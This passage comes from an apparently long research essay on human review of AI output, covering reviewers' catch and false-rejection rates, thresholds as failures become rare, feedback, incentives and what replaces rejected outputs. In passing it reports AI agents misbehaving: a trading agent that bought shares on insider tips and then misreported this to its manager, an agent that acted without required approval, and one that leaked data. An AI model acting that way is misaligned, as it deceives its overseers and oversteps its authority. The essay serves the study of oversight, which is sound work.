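| Unassisted | Gemini | 36.2% | 22.2% | 0.4 | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Given subtasks | Gemini | 21.8% | 10.7% | 0.5 | 64.5% | 63.4% |

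Candidate answers and subtasks both made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Candidate answers also seem to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Subtasks left that ability, measured by d′, about the same, so they mostly made people more inclined to accept the model's answer.

Because of this shift, the committee with subtasks was the only one in the table to beat its model. It corrected fewer errors than the unassisted committee, but it overruled less than half as many correct answers. At Gemini's failure rate on these items, the unassisted committee is the better reviewer if stopping a failure is worth more than keeping about 1.4 good answers. If the failure rate were 5%, with the same H and F, stopping a failure would have to be worth more than keeping about 15.

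On one item, the candidate answers misled people. An AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but hadn't acted directly on them. According to the answer key, this report was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips. All three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet's candidates included both "yes, deceptive" and "no", with reasons for each. All three raters who saw them chose "yes", though they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters were in "no". On deception items where Sonnet's favoured candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet favoured, so they must have found the same wrong answer persuasive.

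The comparison between conditions is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Shi and colleagues could not establish that they had assigned people to conditions at random, and some groups were small. Eleven people made all the unassisted judgements about the robot, compared with 21 with candidate answers and 43 with subtasks. Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, but differences between the people in each group could explain part of that fall.

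The researchers then looked for a rule that would pick the committee's answer when it was right and the model's otherwise. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. People caught errors that the AI missed, but nothing the researchers measured reliably identified those cases.

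### Teachers checking an AI's marking

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, report both a catch rate and a false rejection rate for people reviewing AI output. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that any scores had been changed.

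If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and rejected 10% of the 80 correct scores. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion, c, of about +0.7, which means the experts were fairly reluctant to reject. The area under the ROC curve, which uses the whole range of agreement ratings, was 0.77. Assuming two bell curves of equal width, that area corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0, close to the 1.1 from the two rates.

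The AI's original scores also contained errors, differing from the researchers' reference scores by two points or more in 8% of cases. If the experts caught those errors as often as the planted ones, they would reject 35 bad scores and 92 good ones in every 1,000, so a little over a quarter of their rejections would be right. If review were free, the gate would raise net value only if stopping a bad score were worth more than keeping about 2.6 good ones. That is plausible when the score decides whether a school uses a video, but less so for informal feedback.

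Spotting a bad AI score did not lead the experts to change their own scores. They revised them in 21% of cases after seeing an AI score with a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct one. In a real review, noticing a fault does not help if the reviewer still approves the output.

### Overruling a better judge

A person may also have the power to overrule an AI that is much better than they are at the task. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge written statements about events such as car accidents and operations, some true and some false. Each statement appeared beside a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. The researchers generated these verdicts themselves, made them right either 89% or 54% of the time, and told people which accuracy to expect.

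With the better detector, people's final judgements had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. (The paper's discussion mislabels these figures as accuracy.) In terms of d′ for telling lies from truths, this is a fall from about 1.8 to 1.0. Participants answered on a sliding scale, and they must have changed some of the detector's verdicts, not just how confident they were in them. If they had kept every verdict, the area could not have dropped below about 0.79, even if they had been most confident where the detector was wrong.

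With the poor detector, people reached 0.57, a d′ of about 0.25, which was not significantly better than the detector's own 0.54. This also suggests that they could add little themselves. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to move further from its verdicts. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a real algorithm was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

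Decades of research have found that people detect lies at about chance level. This is an extreme case, but the same problem can arise in any review where the reviewer's confidence doesn't come from skill at the task.

### What makes failures easier to tell apart

The clearest evidence of what reviewers do and where they go wrong comes from software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and an AI coding agent to write the code. A third of the agent's solutions were correct. Another third failed the automatic tests and came with a comment pointing to the problem. The rest had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the tests but broke one of the requirements.

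People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. This catch rate doesn't account for how often they found fault with correct solutions. If they had done so 39% of the time, their d′ would be zero, and at 5% it would be about 1.4. Still, the catch rates show which conditions matter.

People catch more faults when the faults are easier to see. They readily saw that something was wrong when the tests failed, but they resolved 75% of silent defects in one task and only 8% in another. The easiest task asked for code to total a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would show a nonzero balance that should have been zero, but testing a cancelled charge, which is also sensible, would reveal nothing. In EduPanel, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. With the same 10% false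 rejection rate, d′ rises from about 0.7 for two-point errors to 1.4 for four-point errors. A single figure for a reviewer therefore depends heavily on the mix of faults.

**Expertise.** Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures mean little, but the trend is what most people would expect. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success. Reviewers need expertise in the subject of the output. One video that the EduPanel experts scored put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, even though they had teaching experience. One of them said they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

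A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still be useful if they know the particular things it gets wrong. Shi and colleagues found that unassisted committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, even though Gemini was more accurate than the committees overall. Gemini and Sonnet tended to make the same mistakes.

In the coding study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer average includes time spent fixing the defect, so the difference is weak evidence that taking longer helps people find defects. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people took did not consistently go with higher accuracy. Telling reviewers to take longer probably does little unless they have something useful to do with the time.

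In 35 of the 71 cases with a silent defect, the participant did something that exposed it, such as running a revealing example. They recognised the problem in 30 of these. In most of the other cases, they relied on the tests or made general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right evidence. For Citizens Advice supervisors, the equivalent would be reading the paragraph of guidance that applies to the client rather than checking that the answer has a link.

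Plausible answers can also lead people to neglect evidence. On the fact-finding questions, showing committees candidate answers lowered their accuracy by 26 points. Sonnet had written the three candidates without access to a search engine, and raters who saw them might otherwise have found the answer themselves. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict.

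*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on simulated days of office work. Each task came with a written list of checks, such as getting a manager's agreement before making an offer to a customer. An AI judge graded the agents, and people reviewed its rulings. Two human reviewers working separately gave the same verdict on 90.4% of checks.

The raw agreement rate overstates how well the reviewers agreed, because agents pass most checks and two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. If both reviewers marked the same share of checks as failed, the raw rate and kappa imply that this share was about 14%. A reviewer would then fail about 67% of the checks that their colleague failed and 6% of those that their colleague passed. With the colleague as the standard, d′ is about 2. The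 colleague makes mistakes too, so the true value is probably higher. Reviewers agreed least on whether the agent had kept a secret, which an agent can reveal by the way it declines to share it.

In the same study, Barres and colleagues asked five AI models to read records of the agents' days without the list and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the days that the judge had failed using the checks. In one task, an agent working as a television programming director offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. The five models read the two failed days three times each and approved the agent's conduct on all 30 readings. In 19 of those readings they described the offer and said it was fine, so they had noticed the act but did not know, or did not apply, the rule it broke. People might have done better than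 these AI reviewers, but a person new to the company wouldn't know the rule either.

### Reviewers' confidence

The coding study found little evidence that reviewers know when a task is beyond their ability. When participants missed a defect and rated their confidence that the code met every requirement, they chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants resolved 51% of defects in the next three, up from 28%, but their confidence matched their success no better than before.

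People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own checks with each other, because people who generally gave higher ratings did not generally check more.

Agreement among reviewers is also a weak predictor of whether they are right. In Shi and colleagues' data, the three raters' level of agreement predicted whether the committee was right with an area under the curve of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Sonnet's stated confidence in its own answers did better, at 0.73.

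### Planted errors and faulty answer keys

Most evidence on catch rates comes from errors that researchers planted or selected, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI makes in ordinary use. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores because the experts' consensus was unclear or because seeing the error required knowledge from outside the video. They would have discarded an error like the DNA mistake, so their 44% catch rate is probably too high for natural errors. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their silent defects to pass the tests. In real projects, tests catch some of the agent's mistakes before a person looks for them, so a catch rate for all mistakes would be higher than 39%.

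Shi and colleagues used errors that the models had made themselves, but on items selected to be hard. Their raters' d′ of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence about routine work, where a correct answer may be easy to recognise. Failures are also far more common in experiments than in most real output, which can affect how readily people reject answers.

The labels used to score reviewers can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets with at least 90% correct labels, and they describe a case where raters who were marked wrong appear to have been right. The raters had called an AI agent's behaviour suspicious, and the record showed it leaking data, but the label seems to have recorded only whether the leak succeeded. If one label in ten is wrong, and good and bad items are equally common, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will appear to catch 90% of failures and falsely reject 10% of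 good outputs, which gives a measured d′ of about 2.6. The distortion is smaller for weak reviewers and could not explain a d′ as low as 0.4.

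## Where reviewers set the threshold for rejecting

The best threshold rises as failures become rarer, so a person who reviews the output of an improving AI should need more and more evidence of a fault before rejecting. Psychologists have studied whether people adjust this way, mostly with search tasks such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage or tumours in medical scans. The target in these tasks corresponds to a failure at a review gate. When targets became rare, people's thresholds rose in some experiments and fell in others.

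### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets that were present either half the time or 1% of the time. People missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones, according to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call the higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence effect. False alarms usually fall as misses rise, as happens when people raise their threshold for reporting a target.

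*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches with targets in about half of the trials to searches with rare targets, usually in 2–5% of trials. The criterion, c, was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while d′ did not change significantly. The criterion shifted more when the frequency of targets dropped more, and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift is probably too high, because small studies reported larger shifts than large ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

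A leading explanation is that people set one threshold for how much evidence they need before reporting a target and another for how long they search before giving up. Both thresholds shift when targets are rare. A reviewer who expects a long document to be fine may likewise demand more evidence of a fault and stop reading sooner.

Researchers treat the low-prevalence effect as a danger because missing a weapon or a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm. When the two errors are closer in severity, a reviewer using the best threshold will miss a larger share of failures as they become rarer.

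### Prevalence-induced concept change

In 2018 Levari and colleagues reported a shift in the opposite direction, which they named prevalence-induced concept change. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe the standard version of the experiment. People see one dot at a time, coloured somewhere between blue and purple, and say whether it is blue. At first, half the dots come from the blue end of the range, and later far fewer do. As blue dots become scarce, people who get no feedback call more of the ambiguous dots blue. Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when threatening faces became rare among neutral ones, and when unethical research proposals became rare among acceptable ones.

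At a review gate, this would mean that a supervisor who once rejected answers for misstating the law starts rejecting them for an awkward sentence or a missing caveat. The shift is especially harmful as the AI improves, because there are more good answers to reject. Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 1 has a criterion that falls from 0 to −0.5 while the failure rate drops from 10% to 1%. Per thousand outputs, the reviewer goes from rejecting 278 good ones to rejecting 495, and now stops only about eight failures.

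### Feedback and the direction of the shift

Lyu and colleagues found in earlier experiments that the threshold could move in either direction, depending on feedback. As blue dots became rare, people who learned after each answer whether they were right became less likely to call dots from the same range of colours blue, while people without feedback tended to call more of them blue.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to balance misses and false alarms. The two are about equally common when half of the items are targets. When targets become rare, most mistakes are false alarms, and people who get feedback can see this and report fewer targets. The volunteer who reviews benefits advice at a 5% failure rate makes about 19 false rejections for every missed failure, so full feedback would give them a strong reason to reject less.

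Without feedback, people know only how often they have said yes or no. Someone who keeps saying no may conclude that targets are rare, or may suspect that they are missing some and start saying yes more readily. A person who is sure of each answer can work out how common targets are even without feedback.

Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern holds for experts. They showed images of white blood cells to 25 people with no relevant training and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists. Participants had to pick out blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Everyone judged 360 images with feedback after each answer and 360 without it. In both sets, blasts made up half of the first 120 images and 20% of the rest. The researchers did not tell participants how common blasts were.

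The table gives the average criterion in each condition, calculated from Lyu and colleagues' published regression. The last column is the best criterion at 20% for someone with that group's d′, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

| Group | Feedback | c at 50% blasts | c at 20% blasts | Best c at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Yes | −0.04 | 0.55 | 2.3 |
| Novices | No | 0.45 | 0.39 | 1.9 |
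| Professionals | Yes | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Professionals | No | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.9 |

With feedback, both groups moved their thresholds in the right direction but covered less than a third of the distance from neutral to the best threshold. Without feedback, neither group's threshold moved significantly. The average thresholds without feedback started high partly because about half of the participants had already done the images with feedback and kept a stricter standard of evidence afterward. The professionals who began without feedback were also reluctant to report blasts, perhaps because they were used to blasts being uncommon.

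A much larger study gave a similar result. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, analysed more than 300,000 judgements by 803 people about whether marks in photographs of skin were moles or melanomas. When melanomas fell from 50% to 20% of images, the criterion rose significantly among people who received feedback. Among those who did not, it went from 0.34 to 0.31, which could easily be chance.

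The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues also supports a role for feedback. The threshold rose about one standard deviation more in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). Summaries at the end of a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all of that evidence came from one publication.

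Feedback therefore only partly explains which way thresholds move. It reliably pushes them up when targets are rare, but removing it usually leaves them about where they were. Lyu and colleagues note that concept change is most consistent when the category has no clear standard, as with "blue" or "unethical". Concept change is thus a greater risk when reviewers decide whether an AI's advice is good enough to send, which is more like judging a research proposal, than when they check a figure against its source, which is more like looking for a gun in a suitcase.

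People can also raise their thresholds without feedback if they know how rare targets are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students judged blood cells after hearing what share were blasts. When the share was 10%, students missed 51% of the blasts on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because most of them made the same mistake.

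### What reviewers learn about their mistakes

In the experiments with feedback, participants learned about every mistake they made. Reviewers at a gate almost never get such complete feedback. Wolfe points out that airport screeners may learn about some of their alarms, because staff open the bag on the spot, but probably hear nothing about weapons they miss. A review gate probably has the reverse pattern. Reviewers seldom find out that a rejected output was good, because nobody uses it, but they may hear about a failure they let through if someone complains.

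We can infer from these experiments that reviewers' thresholds will tend to stay too low as an AI improves, but no experiment described here tested this at a real gate. A reviewer who gets no feedback is likely to keep the threshold they formed when failures were common. If reviewers get feedback only about failures they missed, their threshold may even fall.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments that distorted feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which Kunar and colleagues gave people exaggerated reports of their misses. People lowered their thresholds so far that the low-prevalence effect reversed. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images for prizes. Blasts always made up 20% of the images to be labelled, but the researchers varied the share of blasts in a separate set of images that came with feedback.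 People adjusted to the feedback. When that share was 50% instead of 20%, they missed fewer blasts, and their mistakes were more evenly divided between misses and false alarms.

Training can have a lasting effect for the same reason. Wolfe found that a block of 80 images with feedback affected participants' criterion in the next block, even a day or more later. People who had just seen many melanomas reported them more readily, and those who had seen few became more reluctant to report them. Training reviewers on examples of which half are faulty may therefore teach them to reject too much.

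Knowing that the AI is rarely wrong could counteract all this, as it did for the students who knew how common blasts were. A reviewer also learns of a false rejection if the person waiting for the answer complains about the delay, or if somebody goes to rewrite the output and finds nothing to fix.

### Blame for missed failures

The best threshold uses the values of L and C for the organisation and the people it serves, but a reviewer also has personal stakes. If a harmful answer goes out, the log records who approved it. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* notes that a physician who uses an AI for decision support might be held responsible for its errors as the final decision maker. But when a good answer is rejected, nobody harmed by the rejection can trace it to the reviewer.

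Suppose stopping a failure is worth ten good answers to the organisation, but a reviewer fears a missed failure a hundred times as much as a false rejection. With d′ = 1 and a 5% failure rate, the criterion that suits the reviewer is about −1.7. Per thousand outputs, they catch 49 of the 50 failures and reject 833 of the 950 good answers. The organisation loses about 340C, whereas the same reviewer with a neutral threshold would have gained it 53C. The reviewer is responding sensibly to their own position, not showing a lack of skill or care.

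This argument comes from the formula, and evidence comparing blame for the two kinds of mistake is hard to find. Experiments show that payoffs can affect detection. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although a target's frequency had more influence than its reward. Fear of blame may affect a real reviewer far more than a small laboratory payment would, or much less if nobody ever traces a failure back to them.

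### Attitudes to AI and the effort of correcting it

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted, and four of those had a wrong figure. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. The extra work raised the threshold for rejecting, so those who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but made fewer false rejections, and their accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% against 66%).

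Rejection rates also varied with attitudes to AI and automation, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier. Participants with a low opinion of them rejected more figures, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. But four in seven figures were wrong, which favoured people inclined to reject. If one in twenty had been wrong, the sceptics' extra false rejections would have reduced their accuracy much more, and they might have been the worse reviewers.

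The experiment also tested whether people adapt to the AI's apparent reliability. The AI's first three figures were either all right or all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to participants' next seven judgements. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect either. Three examples may be too few to change how people judge the AI, but the result fits the finding that people who get no feedback barely adjust their thresholds when the failure rate changes.

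One of the figures shows how a lack of knowledge can produce false rejections. It was correct, but seeing why required knowing that there are two ways to count the emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Participants also caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the accounting rules, so they would have done better on these few items by reversing every verdict.

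### Work with an AI label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that 1,339 Greek teachers were no more likely to reject a proposed mark when told it came from an AI than when told it came from a colleague. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed this mark at random to a colleague or to an AI. The right mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the proposal was either too harsh or too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

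When the proposal was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their marks were off by 1.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 when they thought it came from a colleague. In a regression, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers corrected the AI's harsh proposals less even though they rated it lower than the colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness.

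Every proposed mark in this experiment was wrong, so it can't measure the false rejection rate. The AI label may have raised the teachers' threshold for rejecting a mark or made them worse at seeing the error. Goulas and colleagues found that deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology. This is consistent with Beck and colleagues' finding about people who like AI.

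### Accounts of the AI's own checking

The explanation an AI often supplies with its output can also shift a reviewer's threshold. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, longer accounts of the assistant's checking led AI reviewers to reject more good recommendations, but the size of the effect varied greatly among the five models. The false rejection rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates of the two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Every model caught at least 94% of the bad recommendations in every condition.

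In about 60% of the false rejections, the reviewer complained of not being able to tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated that complaint, but Qwen's false rejection rate still rose from 25% to 65% as the accounts became more elaborate. In many of the remaining rejections, Qwen treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed to meet. Qwen's confidence scores did not help identify false rejections, since they averaged 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it rightly accepted one.

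Chen and colleagues calculate that when half of the recommendations are bad, a detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false rejection. If 5% were bad, and reviewers missed errors and made false rejections at the same rates, a missed error would have to be about 285 times as bad.

People may react in the opposite way. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make diagnoses with advice from an AI. Adding explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The explanations seem to have made them more willing to accept the advice without making them better at judging it.

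### Reviewers who approve too readily

Much of the research on human oversight is about people who accept an AI's mistakes. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 48 participants classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers call them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the researchers reduced its accuracy from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

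The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong, so they let 42% of its errors stand. They did so even though the display in that block also showed a different recording from the one they were hearing. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

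Half of the participants had to give their own verdict before seeing the AI's, a common suggestion for keeping reviewers alert. In the last block, they got 52% correct, compared with 65% for the other participants. Their first verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, but their confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants wrongly doubted themselves rather than the AI.

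In the first block, the same people also rejected good output. With the AI right 90% of the time, they scored 81%, so they must have overruled between about 10% and 21% of its correct verdicts. If they caught its errors as often in that block as in the last, their d′ was about 1.2 and c about +0.4. People with these values approve a lot of bad output and still do worse than the AI alone when it is usually right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a similar combination in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, but they also tried less hard when the AI was confident.

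Reviewers can reasonably put in less effort when an AI seldom fails. As failures become rarer, an organisation has to pay reviewers more to get them to check carefully, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose the organisation pays a bonus for each correct final output, careful checking catches 70% of failures, and the reviewer would need £1 to make up for the effort of each check. At a 5% failure rate, checking raises the chance of a correct output by 3.5 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least £29. At a 1% failure rate, it has to be at least £143, and the organisation would pay it on nearly every output, including those that nobody needed to check.

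Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this result. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More complicated schemes based only on accuracy may slow the growth, but the payment still increases without limit as p approaches zero. They solve this by planting errors with known answers. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation facing this problem may delay adopting better AI, do without oversight, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

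In the model that Yin and colleagues use, checking never spoils a correct output. But when false rejections are possible, paying a weak reviewer for accuracy can lead them to approve everything. At a 5% failure rate, the volunteer would be right more often by doing this than by using a neutral threshold. Approving everything would also be best for the organisation if false approvals and false rejections were equally bad.

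A reviewer who approves nearly everything rejects few good answers but also catches few failures. With d′ = 1 and a criterion of +2, the volunteer would catch three of the 50 failures in a thousand answers and reject six good ones. At L = 10C, this gains about 27C before counting the time spent. If each review takes time worth a tenth of a good answer, the gate loses about 73C overall. It also can't be relied on to stop failures, because 47 of the 50 still get through.

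## What replaces a rejected output

L and C depend on what replaces a rejected output. When the volunteer rejects an AI-written answer about housing payments, the client might get the volunteer's own answer, an edited version of the AI's, a second attempt from the AI, a specialist's answer next week, or no answer. A false rejection does little harm if the replacement is just as good. Rejecting a wrong answer does little good if the client then gets another wrong one.

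### A replacement that is right with probability r

Suppose the replacement is right with probability r, whether or not the AI's answer was right, and a right answer is worth v more than a wrong one. Rejecting a failure swaps a wrong answer for one that is right with probability r, which gains rv on average. Rejecting a good answer swaps a right answer for one that is wrong with probability 1 − r, which loses (1 − r)v. Therefore

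L/C = r / (1 − r)

If review is free, the break-even base rate becomes

p* = F(1 − r) / [Hr + F(1 − r)]

For reviewers with a neutral threshold, this gives:

| Replacement is right | L/C | p* at d′ = 0.5 | p* at d′ = 1 | p* at d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 31% | 23% | 11% |
| 80% | 4 | 14% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.9% | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
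| 99% | 99 | 0.67% | 0.45% | 0.19% |

A gate with a weak reviewer and excellent replacements can therefore do better than one with a good reviewer and poor replacements. The volunteer's gate was worthwhile at a 5% failure rate when L = 10C, a ratio that corresponds to replacements that are right 91% of the time.

The value v cancels out of the ratio, so high stakes alone don't justify a gate. If wrong advice from the AI could get a client evicted, so could wrong advice from whoever writes the replacement. The stakes only affect whether a gain in accuracy is worth the reviewer's time. (This changes if the replacement's mistakes are milder than the AI's, for example because a volunteer who is unsure tells the client to ring the council.)

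A gate increases the number of right answers only if the replacements are right more often than the answers they replace. At a 5% failure rate, 89% of the answers that the volunteer rejects are right, so the replacements must be right more than 89% of the time. The gate leaves 96 fewer right answers per thousand if the replacements are right 60% of the time, and 18 more if they are right 95% of the time.

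### Replacements that fail on the same questions

Questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Let a be the chance that the replacement is right when the AI was wrong, and b the chance that it is right when the AI was right. Then

L/C = a / (1 − b)

Suppose a colleague's replacements are right on 83% of the questions the AI gets right but only 30% of those it gets wrong. At a 5% failure rate, the colleague is right about 80% of the time overall. The simple model puts the volunteer's break-even rate at 10%, but with these two accuracies it is 20%. Measuring a colleague's average accuracy therefore isn't enough, because a correct rejection is only useful if the colleague can answer the questions the AI gets wrong.

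**The reviewer's own answer.** On a yes-or-no question, the replacement is the opposite answer, so a is 1, b is 0 and L equals C. On an open question the reviewer can do worse, because someone who rightly rejects a wrong figure may still not know the right one. Someone who rejects a correct figure because they misremember the rule will probably write down the misremembered figure. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the volunteer's break-even rate rises to 50%.

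The AI can replace a rejected output with a second attempt. If the second attempt were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, any reviewer better than chance would raise accuracy. If the volunteer also reviewed each new attempt until one passed, they would do about 1.5 reviews per accepted answer, and the failure rate would fall from 5% to 2.3%. But an AI tends to repeat its mistakes, and if it repeats every answer exactly, the review only wastes time. A correct answer that contains a surprising rule may also look wrong on every attempt and never be accepted.

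If nothing replaces a rejected answer, the client gets neither the benefit G of a right answer nor the harm D of a wrong one, so L is D and C is G. The severity of a failure does matter here, because withholding an answer can't cause the harm that a wrong one would. But clients who get no answer usually find a replacement themselves, perhaps by guessing, asking a friend or using another chatbot, and the organisation never sees how good it is.

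### Delay

A correct replacement is worth less if it arrives late. Suppose the client loses a fraction w of the value v by waiting. Rejecting a failure then gains (r − w)v and rejecting a good answer loses (1 − r + w)v, so waiting has the same effect as lowering r by w. A specialist who is always right but whose delay loses the client a tenth of v is equivalent to an instant replacement that is right 90% of the time. If a client has to appeal by Friday and the specialist replies on Monday, w may exceed r, and even a correct rejection may leave the client worse off.

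Rejections can also delay other tasks. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose members review AI drafts and redo the faulty ones, while new tasks arrive at random. The average wait before anyone starts on a task is proportional to ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the team is busy. This factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The wait also grows when tasks vary more in length, as they do when most drafts need a quick look and a few need a long repair.

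In their model, repairs come from errors that slip past the reviewer. False rejections also create repair work, and a weak reviewer makes many of them. Suppose an answer arrives every 12 minutes on average, a review takes 4 minutes, and the volunteer spends another 20 minutes rewriting each rejected answer. At a 5% failure rate, the volunteer is busy 88% of the time, and answers wait an average of 69 minutes for review. If the volunteer made only the 35 correct rejections per thousand answers and no false ones, they would be busy 39% of the time and the average wait would be about 2.4 minutes. Clients whose answers are accepted wait just as long for review as those whose answers are rejected, so counting only the value of the rejected answers understates C.

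Bartolucci and Vivo show that congestion also changes the best way to review. As the queue grows, time spent on one draft delays more tasks, so a sensible reviewer passes more drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest. That may be an improvement if most of the rejections were false, but it also means review is weakest when the team is busiest, whatever the failure rate.

### Editing AI work

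A reviewer who edits an answer usually keeps most of it, so b can be close to 1 if they change only what they know to be wrong. People don't always rework AI output well. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions. Some worked alone, and the others could use one of 13 AI models through a chat window. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7.

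On analysis and writing tasks that needed no other tools, people averaged 3.52 alone and 4.34 with AI. Merali also collected answers from the models alone. Their average grade rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the most capable models averaged above 6. The work people produced with AI stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they had. People improved on the work of weak models, whose own answers would have earned 3.3 to 3.7, but those with the strongest models handed in work that was more than a point and a half worse than the model's own answer.

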